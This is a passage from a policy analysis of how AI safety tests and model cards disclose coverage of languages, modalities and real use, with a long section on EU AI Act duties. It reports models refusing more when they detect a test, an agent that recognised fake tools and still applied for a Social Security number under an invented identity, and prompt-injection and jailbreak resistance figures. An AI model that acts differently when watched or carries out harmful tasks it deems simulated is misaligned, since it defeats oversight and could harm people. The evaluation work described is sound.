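Even the best of these results was lower than the result for the worst category in the network's earlier chat exercise, but the two exercises used different models and topics. The pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Grading was harder too. One model judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23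 to 41%.

A pass on the password task shows that the agent can notice a secret in a list of tweets, but it is no evidence about harmful content, because the task contains no harmful request. For the same reason, a chatbot that refuses every question about poison might still fail the password task. Some passes are weak evidence even about planted instructions, because the agent copied the instruction as ordinary text without treating it as an order, and a more realistic attack might have worked.

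The pooled rate also combines skills that a buyer may need to assess separately. A company whose agent reads incoming email would want the result on planted instructions. Accidental leaks may matter more for an office assistant that only staff can use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a follow-up exercise with South Korea on such leaks.

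### Test prompts and real conversations

Test prompts usually differ from what people write. MLCommons says its AILuminate prompts are clear-cut by design and "are not real prompts." Clear-cut prompts make the answers easier to grade, but people in trouble are often vague, and they may mention the important fact ten messages before asking the question. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, also lists the benchmark's reliance on single exchanges as a limitation.

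Tests can make a product look more dangerous than it is in use. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the team, in *Beyond Simulations*. Ash failed between 0.4% and 11.27% of the time on published tests about suicide and self-injury. In 20,000 real conversations, the team found three mentions of self-injury that did not trigger crisis resources, or 0.38% of the conversations a model judge had flagged as risky.

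The comparison is less favorable to Ash than it looks. The tests used the model alone, while a separate risk detector also protected real users. The 11.27% counts every direct answer, even those to questions that clinicians considered low-risk. Clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the detector had missed, so they could not find cases that both had missed. The team calls the result a lower bound on failures.

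Tests can also miss problems that arise in real use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 14,420 real health conversations in four countries of the Global South, each handled by a single model. In every country, the share rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The newer models may have refused less and kept people talking longer. People may also have brought them more serious problems, in which case the models did not necessarily get worse. Either way, a health ministry could not have concluded from better benchmark scores that the risk in these conversations was falling.

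### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave more cautiously when they have reason to think someone is testing them. In October 2026, Garg, Mitra and colleagues measured this in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada (*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, 2026). They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language, sending each request once without a note and once with each of four notes, for a total of 47,880 answers. The table gives the percentage-point change in refusals compared with no note.

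| Note added to the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs answers to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| A safety team reviews the logged answers | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety test with a score | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests in all four models and all six languages. Refusals rose by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the Indian languages level with English. If a developer's prompts showed that they were a test, the developer could therefore report equal safety across languages when everyday users would find a gap.

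The 13.8-point figure does not estimate how much ordinary tests exaggerate safety, because testers rarely tell a model that it is being tested. Garg and colleagues did not measure how often the models recognize a test without being told, and they tested only mid-sized models with reasoning switched off. They also cite earlier work in English that found little or no effect in most models.

Recognizing a test can also have the opposite effect. In the agent exercise, some models realized that the tools were fake and carried out the harmful task anyway. One invented an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically." That answer does not show what the agent would have done with a real government website.

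The style of a prompt can affect how a model responds even when the prompt doesn't mention a test. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave one open model the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam-like wording led to much longer reasoning, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. Testers could check for such effects by running part of each test in both styles and publishing the difference in results.

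### What a developer can usefully declare

Since nobody can list every possible input, a developer has to choose which dimensions to declare. A dimension is worth declaring if it is known to change results, if a few words can describe it, and if the developer already has the information. Topic and writing style meet the first condition but not the second. These five meet all three, and the examples describe an invented test of a clinic's voice assistant:

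| Dimension | Example of a statement |
|---|---|
| Modality, in and out | Spoken Swahili in and out; 40 Kenyan speakers; graders listened to the answers |
| Length and direction of conversation | 1 to 60 turns; in half of the conversations the caller became more distressed |
| Tools and permissions | Simulated appointment calendar; no access to patient records |
| Version and setting | Version 2.1 in the clinic's app, with its filter and system prompt, June 2026 |
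| Source of the inputs | 300 calls drawn at random from a pilot in Nairobi in March 2026, with the callers' consent |

These entries set limits, much like the driving conditions a carmaker declares for an automated vehicle. A buyer who expects 200-turn conversations can see that nobody has tested conversations that long.

The last row is there because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs in use. Suppose a model fails in 1% of single messages and 8% of long conversations. If the test is 90% single messages and 10% long conversations, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. If 60% of a clinic's patients hold long conversations with the same model and the rest send single messages, the rate there is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8%, or 5.2%.

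The clinic can do this calculation itself if the developer publishes both rates and the clinic knows its own mix. The calculation won't work if the developer tested no long conversations, or if the long conversations of the clinic's patients differ in kind from the ones tested, as the matched pairs in *Lost in Delusion* show.

A developer that calls its test "representative of use" is claiming that the mix of inputs in the test matches the mix in actual use. Nobody can check that claim without knowing whose use the developer means, in which product and when. For example, the 20,000 conversations with Ash came from people who had chosen a mental health app and agreed to share their data, so those conversations may not resemble the ones people have with a general chatbot.

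Researchers can also deliberately select unrepresentative real conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) draws on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For one part of its test, it kept only conversations in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. To study episodes of psychological harm, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built the DelusionEval test from transcripts of real people's conversations with chatbots. These are good ways to look for failures but can't show how common failures are.

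The source and the model version also need dates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the same programming interface twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behavior had completely reversed.

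## What model cards and system cards state now

Developers already publish some of what a coverage statement would contain. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* measures how much of it concerns languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and eight were closed. They asked five yes-or-no questions about each release:

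- Does the developer disclose the mix of languages in the training data?
- Does it report results on any multilingual benchmark?
- Does it list the languages it evaluated?
- Does it name a method for detecting contamination?
- Does it report what it found about contamination?

Each release earned one point per yes, and the average score was 1.87 out of 5. The 15 open-weight releases averaged 2.47, and the eight closed releases averaged 0.75. None of the closed releases disclosed its training languages, and only one listed the languages it evaluated. Nine of the open-weight releases disclosed their training languages, and 11 listed the languages they evaluated.

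Fifteen of the 23 releases reported a multilingual benchmark, but only 12 listed the languages, so at least three did not say which languages their benchmark covered.

The Aya models, from the Canadian company Cohere, were the best documented, with results in 23 to 70 languages. The auditors found little multilingual evidence for GPT, Grok, Mistral 3, OLMo or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that its developers describe as "very English centric." Models built for multilingual countries were not always better documented. Sarvam's training covered 22 Indian languages, but its published evaluation relies mainly on one new benchmark, scored by an AI model.

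Developers also rarely use the same tests. The three most common multilingual datasets each appear in only four of the 23 reports, and they test knowledge, translation and mathematics, not safety.

Only three releases reported any contamination testing, although contamination is common in older test sets. Uppadhyay and colleagues paraphrased the items in nine multilingual datasets and checked whether seven models did better on the original wording. They found signs of contamination in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X (2019) and in none for MILU (2024).

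These datasets test ability, but a public set of harmful prompts can leak in the same way, and a model trained to refuse those prompts would look safer than it is. Outsiders have trouble detecting such leaks. In another test, the auditors showed models the same 100 English questions under two dataset names, and one model's recognition rate differed by 23 percentage points between the names. If developers disclosed whether their test items were public, readers would not have to work this out themselves.

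### Safety results in more than one language

Only four of the 23 releases reported multilingual safety results: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Open-weight developers did better on the five questions, but they did not lead on multilingual results. Cohere's two models are open-weight and Anthropic's two are closed, so two of the 15 open-weight releases reported these results, compared with two of the eight closed ones.

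The count of four does not show how many languages or prompts the tests covered. It also seems inconsistent with the scores for closed releases, because two had multilingual safety results but only one listed its evaluation languages. Either one of the Claude releases gave multilingual safety results without naming the languages, or the auditors applied the question about listing languages only to tests of ability.

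Google disclosed that its Gemma 3 safety prompts were all in English, but a developer can also publish safety results without stating the language. The audit therefore goes too far when it concludes that the other 19 releases either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, shows why that guess could be wrong. OpenAI describes many test conditions:

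| Test | Inputs | OpenAI's safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harms | Conversations based on difficult examples from real use | Off |
| Self-harm and violence | Conversations in which harmful intent emerges gradually | Tested with and without a system that connects warning signs across conversations |
| Users under 18 | Difficult examples, some adversarial, in six categories | Protections for minors on |
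| Agent tasks | Requests on which the model can act, for example through plugins | Not stated for this test |
| Images | Forbidden requests that combine text and images | Not stated for this test |
| Known jailbreaks | Prompts that attacker models wrote to get around safeguards | Off |
| Adaptive attacks | Several turns, in which the attacker adjusts to the answers | Off |

OpenAI's descriptions of its tests are informative, but none of them names a language. On agent tasks, for example, OpenAI graded the model's actions as well as its text. Half of the known jailbreaks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes them a better test of whether the training generalizes.

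People use OpenAI's products in many languages, so conversations based on real use may well include several, though OpenAI may have kept only the English ones.

#### A vague description

OpenAI describes its everyday-harm test as "conversations representative of challenging examples from production data." The sample therefore represents only the hard cases, rather than production use as a whole. OpenAI makes this clear by explaining that it built the test around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and by warning that the error rates do not reflect average use. A 10% failure rate, for example, would not mean that one conversation in ten goes wrong in average use.

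"Production data" is less clear, because the description does not give the number of conversations, their dates, their languages or the products they came from. Choosing hard cases could also change the mix of languages. If earlier models failed more often in Swahili and graders noticed the failures, the test would contain more Swahili than ordinary use does, but it would contain less if the graders missed them.

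Even a random sample of real use can miss a language. If one conversation in 1,000 is in Swahili and a developer samples 1,000 conversations, the chance of drawing no Swahili is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one in 100 is in Swahili, the developer can expect about ten Swahili conversations, and a perfect score on ten is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Readers therefore need the count for each language even when the data come from real users.

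#### A clear description

OpenAI described one test condition more clearly when it updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. It said it ran all safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, with the models "at their lowest reasoning deployment settings." This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI chose the lowest to capture the vast majority of use.

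That sentence gives the condition, the tests it applies to and the reason for the choice. A company that runs the model at a higher setting can see that the published results come from a different setting. OpenAI could describe languages in the same way, such as by writing "All prompts were in English" or "We did not record the languages."

#### What a percentage measures

A coverage statement also has to explain how the developer calculated each result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page. The earlier figure was 96.23%. Both are averages over single attacks. If attacks succeed independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is:

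1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

It was about 98% at the earlier rate, so the improvement is large, but a company whose agent reads thousands of emails still needs other protection.

For adaptive jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure. It gives the attacker multiple attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. A model that scores 99% when attempts are counted separately would score only about 37% on this measure if the attacker had 100 independent attempts.

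#### Several cards for one family of products

Some risks exist in only one modality. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) listed several for speech, including generating a voice without authorization, identifying a speaker, and inferring sensitive traits. A developer that tested speech only by reading its text prompts aloud would miss these risks, so a statement that it "tested speech" should also name the harms it tested for.

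OpenAI now spreads its disclosures over many documents. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6, and several updates to the GPT-6 cards. Separate cards make sense for products with different risks, but customers who combine the products have to work out for themselves what the testing covered overall.

Developers also revise these cards after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September. On September 22 it corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had run the original evaluation with the wrong configuration. It recorded the correction in a public change log, so anyone who had relied on the old figures could see that they had changed. A coverage statement needs a similar log, because a developer may test a language after release or discover that an earlier test was faulty.

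### More detail on catastrophic risks

Developers tend to describe their tests of catastrophic risks more precisely than their tests of everyday harms. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the sections on everyday harms and images start on page 7 and end by page 13, and the image tests take up about a page at most. About 50 pages cover alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend) and how well people can monitor the model. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, contributed to those sections, but OpenAI names none for the everyday-harm tests.

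OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate headings for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It groups the biology tests by the level of danger they are meant to detect. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of one exploratory test, Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results for the test from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made the results public.

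That short description gives readers the number of items, their origin, their approximate date, and good reason to believe that the model had not seen them. Readers can also see that 21 results are too few for a precise estimate. OpenAI's description of the everyday-harm conversations gives none of this information, although far more people have such conversations than use a chatbot to predict experiments.

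Outside testers can also state their test conditions precisely. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that the versions shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One version lacked the biological classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. Another had no biological safeguards, and others had all the safeguards that customers would get.

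The versions with full safeguards refused every request for help in evading screening, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version without classifiers that refused every request. The statement "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" would therefore have been true of the full product from the start, but mostly false of the early version without classifiers.

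Anthropic also names individual tests for catastrophic risks. The summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists four of the cybersecurity evaluations on which Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 card includes multilingual and multimodal work among the capabilities Anthropic tested. Those capability tests don't show that safety testing covered the same languages and modalities, since a model can answer exam questions well in Hindi and still handle a conversation about suicide badly.

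Companies probably report catastrophic-risk tests in more detail partly because they base decisions on the results. OpenAI's rules, for example, required stronger safeguards once GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. No comparable published rule applies to a weak result on self-harm in Swahili, so fewer people inside or outside the company have a reason to ask how the testers obtained it.

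Detailed descriptions do not stop models from recognizing tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI reports more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Prompts based on real conversations may help because they look less like a test, which is another reason for developers to disclose where their prompts came from.

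### Not tested, or tested and not reported

When a developer does not mention a language or modality, readers cannot tell whether nobody tested it or the developer left out the result. The same uncertainty appears in documents from several companies:

| Model | What is public about safety testing | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | All prompts were in English | Nothing about the choice of language |
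| Gemma 4 (Google) | Results for text and image prompts | Whether Google tested audio, which three of the five models accept |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Meta did not evaluate all of the more than 100 training languages | Which languages it did evaluate, and whether for safety |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | No multilingual safety results, according to the audit | Whether Moonshot ran such tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Multilingual safety results, according to the audit | The audit does not record the number of languages or prompts |
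| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Results for text, images, adaptive attacks and agent tasks | Which languages the prompts were in |

Google's sentence about Gemma 3, which admits a limitation, is the only one in the table that makes clear which languages the testing covered. Voluntary disclosure can put the more candid company at a disadvantage, because a casual reader might trust Gemma 3 less than a model whose developer didn't mention language, even though that developer may have tested no more than Google did.

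Buyers can't conclude much from a developer's silence about a language when many developers have never tested it. Suppose that 100 developers offer models in Swahili. If all of them had tested the language, those with good results would publish them, and buyers would soon suspect the rest. But if 60 never tested it, 30 tested it and published good results, and ten tested it and hid bad ones, then 70 developers are silent and only one in seven of those is hiding a bad result. Buyers can't tell those ten from the 60 that never tested.

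Requiring an entry for each supported language would separate the two groups. The 60 would write "not tested." The ten would have to publish the result, explain why they were withholding it, or lie. Regulators can also investigate a false entry more easily than an omission, because they can compare it with the company's test records.

The GPT-6 Astra card raises the further possibility that a developer who draws prompts from real use may have tested Swahili without knowing it, because nobody sorted the conversations by language. The developer would then have to report Swahili coverage as "unknown." It could usually replace that entry with a count by running a language detector over the test set and asking speakers to check uncertain cases. This would take much less work than writing new tests, and it might show that the developer already had useful results for several languages.

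The auditors read reports, cards and blog posts, so they could have counted a safety result as omitted when it was published in a separate research paper. A hospital choosing a product would probably miss that result too. A developer that has published such a result elsewhere would only need to link to it in the card.

### What voluntary standards ask for

Developers have some public guidance on what to disclose. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, from the February 2026 India AI Impact Summit, include one titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations." Uppadhyay and colleagues quote its aim as making AI systems effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases."

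The commitment reflects the fact that English results are not enough, and "real-world use cases" could cover speech or long conversations as well as languages. But effectiveness is a different aim from safety. A company could work toward effectiveness by checking that its model summarizes Hindi documents accurately, without testing how the model responds to a Hindi speaker in crisis. A company could also improve its evaluations without publishing any results. A buyer would need it to publish the languages tested, the number of prompts and the scores.

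STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for detailed results, but its checklist leaves out language and modality.

The existing standards together contain most of the parts of a coverage statement. A developer could take the sample details from STREAM, the breakdown by language from the Frontier Model Forum and the modality field from *EvalCards*, and apply them to everyday harms.

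## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

Unlike a voluntary standard, the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is binding on anyone who sells AI in the European Union. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Neither set of rules expressly requires developers to list the languages in which they tested safety. The general duties for high-risk systems come close to implying that they must, at least for the languages in which they market the product. For general-purpose models, most of the relevant information goes to a regulator or to business customers, and the public may see only a summary.

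### When the high-risk rules start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before the deadline. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, which include employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

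Under the amended text, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies time to work with harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and companies that follow them can more easily show that they comply with the law. The standards are an obvious place to specify how companies should describe their test data, including the languages. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes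 the aim as a single set of standards for companies subject to both.

### What the provider has to test, file and disclose

Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, with a page for each provision. The most relevant here are *Article 10* on data, *Article 13* on instructions for use, *Article 15* on accuracy, *Article 42* on presumed compliance, *Article 43* on who checks the system, and *Annex IV* on the technical file.

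Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. That list does not include language, although a hiring tool's setting is hard to describe without mentioning language. The provider must also look for gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

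Under Article 42, if a provider trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting of use, the law presumes that the data suit that setting. A provider without such data has not necessarily broken the law, but it has to show in some other way that its data are suitable.

Articles 13 and 15 cover what the provider must tell the deployer. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear." They must state the system's intended purpose and its level of accuracy, including the measure used. The provider must have tested the system against that level, and it must be one "which can be expected" in use. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, and any that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

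Article 13 also lists the system's performance for the specific groups on whom the deployer will use it, and a specification of the input data or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data. A coverage statement would fit naturally under either item, but the provider has to include these items only "when appropriate."

Annex IV requires the technical file to describe the test data and "their main characteristics," and to include the measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also requires accuracy figures for specific groups. The instructions need group results only "when appropriate," and Annex IV omits those words, though the whole annex applies only as far as it is relevant to the system. A provider might therefore have to give the authorities a group result that it could leave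 out of the instructions.

Small companies may fill in a simplified form from the Commission instead of writing a full technical file. The Omnibus extended this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees that stay under certain financial limits, and many makers of hiring tools are probably small enough to use it. If the form has a field for the languages of the test data, coverage statements could become routine for these companies. Otherwise, most of them may provide only a general description.

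### A hiring tool tested in German and sold in Poland

Suppose a company in Leipzig makes a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The company tested it on 3,000 applications in German, and its recommendations matched those of experienced recruiters on 2,760 (92%). The underlying general-purpose model can also read Polish, so the company translates the menus and prints a Polish brochure. In March 2028, it sells the tool to a warehouse operator in Łódź, although nobody has tested it on Polish applications.

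The brochure matters legally because the Act's definition of intended purpose, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, includes the conditions of use that the provider describes in its "promotional or sales materials." If the company advertises the tool to Polish employers, it cannot claim that Polish applications were never part of the tool's intended purpose.

The test data therefore have to be representative enough for hiring in Poland. German applications are a poor substitute because Polish diplomas and job titles differ, and because the Polish past tense reveals the writer's sex. A woman who managed a team writes "kierowałam" and a man writes "kierowałem." German verbs don't do this. If the company checked for sex discrimination by removing names and photographs from German applications, its result might not hold in Polish, where the verbs could still reveal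 the applicant's sex to the model.

The company also cannot rely on the presumption in Article 42, because it has no test data from the Polish setting. The table compares two ways it could fill in the required documents.

| What the Act requires | Who receives it | A minimal entry | A more useful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main characteristics of the test data | Authorities | 3,000 real job applications from 2026 and 2027 | 3,000 applications in German to 40 employers in Germany; none in Polish |
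| Accuracy, and how the company measured it | Employer and authorities | 92% agreement with recruiters | 92% agreement with recruiters in German; not measured in Polish |
| Circumstances that may affect accuracy | Employer | Unusual page layouts may reduce accuracy | Accuracy is unknown for applications in any language except German |
| Performance for specific groups | Authorities, and the employer when appropriate | 91% for women, 93% for men | The same figures, for German only; not tested on Polish verbs that reveal the applicant's sex |
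| Input specifications | Employer and authorities, as appropriate | PDF files of up to ten pages | PDF files of up to ten pages, in German |

Every minimal entry is true, but the employer in Łódź would learn nothing from them about Polish. In the last useful entry, the instructions specify German applications, which contradicts the brochure aimed at Polish employers. The company would have to test the tool in Polish or stop marketing it in Poland.

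Testing by language is also simpler than some other tests for discrimination. To test whether the tool disadvantages applicants of Ukrainian origin, the company might need data on ethnic origin, which the amended Act lets it process only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. To compare German and Polish applications, it usually needs to know only the language of each application. But testing by language can't replace testing by ethnic origin, since many Ukrainians in Poland apply for jobs in Polish.

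The timing of the first sale could also matter. If the company had put the tool on the market in Germany in November 2027, it could argue that the tool was already on the EU market when the rules began, and that translating menus is not a significant change in design. The tool might then reach Polish employers without being tested in Polish or coming under these rules.

### Whether the Act requires a list of languages

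The argument that the Act already requires the more useful entries starts with the accuracy a deployer can expect. A result from German applications is not evidence of the accuracy an employer in Łódź can expect, so stating only "92%" is arguably neither complete nor correct for that employer. The lack of any Polish test is also a foreseeable circumstance that could affect accuracy.

The recitals, which explain the Act but don't create duties, support this reading. *Recital 74*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to describe performance without misleading statements. Another, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for systems whose strengths and limitations a deployer can understand. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, asks whether robustness tests cover "all relevant scenarios." A Polish application is surely a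 relevant scenario for a tool sold in Poland.

A provider could argue that the Act lets it decide whether to state which languages it tested. None of the provisions on data, accuracy or instructions mentions tested languages, several of the most relevant requirements apply only when appropriate, and the Act does not define the "main characteristics" of test data. Lawmakers can mention languages explicitly when they want to, as California did when it required developers of advanced models to list the languages their models support. The company in Leipzig might also argue that its model reads Polish well, so the German figure is a fair estimate for Polish.

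The first reading is more convincing for a language in which the provider markets the product. Article 10 requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what their data measure and represent, and the claim that German results also hold in Polish is such an assumption. A company that prefers the second reading should therefore still have to record that assumption, and it could then hardly claim not to have foreseen that accuracy might differ in Polish.

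The implied duty is still narrower than a full coverage statement. The company would have to disclose that it had not tested the tool in Polish, but it probably wouldn't have to disclose the same about the 22 official EU languages in which it doesn't sell the tool. If it did test Polish, nothing clearly obliges it to tell the employer how many applications it used, who wrote them or who graded the results. The signed test reports might contain those details, but the employer has no general right to see the reports.

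### Who checks the hiring tool

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its product meets the legal requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which involves no outside body. The provider examines its own technical file and decides whether the system complies, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. It also checks its quality management.

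The person in Leipzig who decided that German data were good enough might therefore also approve the file that records that decision. Biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces, need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

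Authorities can still inspect the file after the sale. National authorities would normally supervise the company's tool, but the Commission's AI Office would usually do so if the company had also developed the underlying model. Under the amended Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. For example, a Polish equality body that received complaints from women could learn that all 3,000 test applications were in German.

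The public will be able to read the instructions for use, though not the technical file. The annex that Mishcon de Reya reproduces requires providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems to upload their instructions to an EU database, except in law enforcement, migration and border control. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the database is public apart from certain security-related areas. A job applicant or journalist could look up the tool and check whether its instructions say which language the accuracy figure applies to.

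### General-purpose models: the Act's own rules

The company in Leipzig did not build the model inside its tool, so it depends on the model's developer for information. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model and what the results were, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning one that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely.

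Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for the AI Office, and Annex XII lists the information for companies that build on the model. Both include the modality and format of the model's inputs and outputs. A company can learn from this that a model accepts speech, but not whether anyone tested its safety with speech. Both annexes also call for information about test data where applicable, but neither lists language as a separate item.

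Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by deliberately attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. For these models, the documentation must also cover the evaluation strategy, the results and the method for identifying limitations. Developers can again decide whether to break the results down by language.

The Omnibus strengthened the position of companies that use someone else's model in a high-risk system. The company and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act, and authorities can now fine those who break this rule. The exception for open-source tools and components does not cover general-purpose models. The company in Leipzig could therefore demand to know whether the developer had ever tested the model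 for sex bias in Polish. It is less clear how the developer of a freely downloadable model is supposed to reach a written agreement with everyone who downloads it.

### The code of practice and its documentation form

The Act's rules for models are brief, so independent experts drew up the *Code of Practice* (Oliver, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that explains one way to follow them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board consider the code an adequate way to show compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that haven't signed are still subject to the Act but have to show compliance in another way.

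The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes the form's categories, which include the model's input and output formats, its intended uses, and the source, type and scope of its datasets. A developer could describe the languages of its data under "scope." The summary lists no category for safety results, so even a complete list of languages would not show whether the model behaved safely in each one.

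Companies that build on a model can also ask for more than the form contains. Signatories promise to give them any additional information they need to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations" for their product. Signatories must answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, and may protect trade secrets. This is the closest the code comes to a coverage statement on request. A company in Leipzig could ask how many test items were in Polish, and that number would be hard to defend as a trade secret. But the promise serves compliance with EU law, so a company in Nairobi with customers only in Kenya probably could not rely on it.

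### What the Safety and Security chapter covers

The code's longest chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who wrote it expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Before releasing a model, each company must send the AI Office a Model Report on the risks, tests and safeguards. The table shows how the chapter treats the main elements of test coverage.

| Element | What the *Code of Practice* requires |
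|---|---|
| Modality | Evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk" |
| Context of use | Test conditions that match the expected use, for example by giving the model the same tools |
| Difference between tests and real use | Evidence that results apply outside the test, for example a record of how the test setting differs from the real one |
| Representative inputs | No separate requirement; the word "representative" describes only a model's reasoning traces |
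| Language | Not mentioned |

The code requires external validity, meaning that results apply outside the test, and this is the strongest basis for arguing that a signatory should disclose which languages it tested. If people use a model in 40 languages and the developer tested it only in English, language is an obvious difference between the test and real-world use. However, the chapter lists a record of such differences as just one example of evidence, so a developer could rely on other evidence and never mention language.

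A second argument rests on the rule that testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous behavior as the people likely to misuse the model. Attackers already translate forbidden requests, so a test team that never tried this would not meet the standard. The argument works well for weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover a user in distress who isn't trying to get around the model's safeguards.

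The Model Report must include all relevant evaluation results, explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, and give at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples might show a test's language even if the developer did not state it, but five are too few to be reliable when a test mixes languages. If a tenth of the items are in languages other than English, the chance that five random samples include none of them is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can request more samples, but asking the developer for a count by language would be easier.

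Outside evaluators also have to test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones. They need expertise in the risk and experience in evaluating models, but the code does not require anyone on the team to be able to read the languages in which people will use the model. This hardly matters for an English-only test of biological knowledge, but it could matter a great deal for a test of manipulation, which is also on the code's list of risks, because persuasion depends on wording and culture.

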